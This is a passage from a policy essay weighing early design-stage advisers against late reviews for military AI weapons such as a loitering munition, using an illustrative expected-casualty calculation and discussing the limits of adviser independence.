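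They argue that a late review of machine learning software lags behind the newest version and also makes any defect harder to fix, because engineers must rework every version built on top of it. Before the makers of the loitering munition collected their training images, an early adviser could have asked them how it would tell a launcher from a fuel truck. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, likewise observes that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate* makes the same case for legal advice, drawing on its author's twenty years of seeing weapons reach military units with problems that were once easy to fix. Its author now works on that problem professionally, and so has an interest in the answer.

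Early advice would lower both T and p in the decision rule. Suppose it cut the review to one month and halved the chance of a serious fault to 10 percent. In War A, the delay would then lead to five deaths and the review would prevent five, so the rule would favor neither choice. The expected total would be 10 deaths either way, down from 20 with a waiver and 25 with a full review. In War B, the review would still be clearly better, with 25 expected deaths against 40 with a waiver. If early advice worked as well as these invented numbers assume, it could save more lives than a better decision about the waiver.

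The proposal's main weakness is that companies could decline the advice. A firm with a troubled design and a close deadline might not want an adviser questioning it. Wood and Hamilton made the advice optional so that it wouldn't add oversight, and companies may speak more frankly to someone who can't punish them. But because the advisers can't block a weapon, they can't replace officials who can.

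Independence would also be a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle program for funding, which weakened their independence as advisers. Even if the government paid them, advisers who spent years inside a company could come to share its confidence in the product.

Early advice also can't guarantee how the final weapon will behave. Wood and Hamilton themselves point out that small changes to a model's training data can shift its behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. The version that troops receive would still need its own tests, and someone would have to judge the results.

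Wood and Hamilton call their idea "no silver bullet", and it would help least in a sudden emergency. A commander who wants a new munition in 60 days gains little from an adviser who joins the company at the start of those 60 days. If the adviser had been there for two years, the three officials would already have much of the evidence when the request arrived, and a one-month review would be far more realistic.
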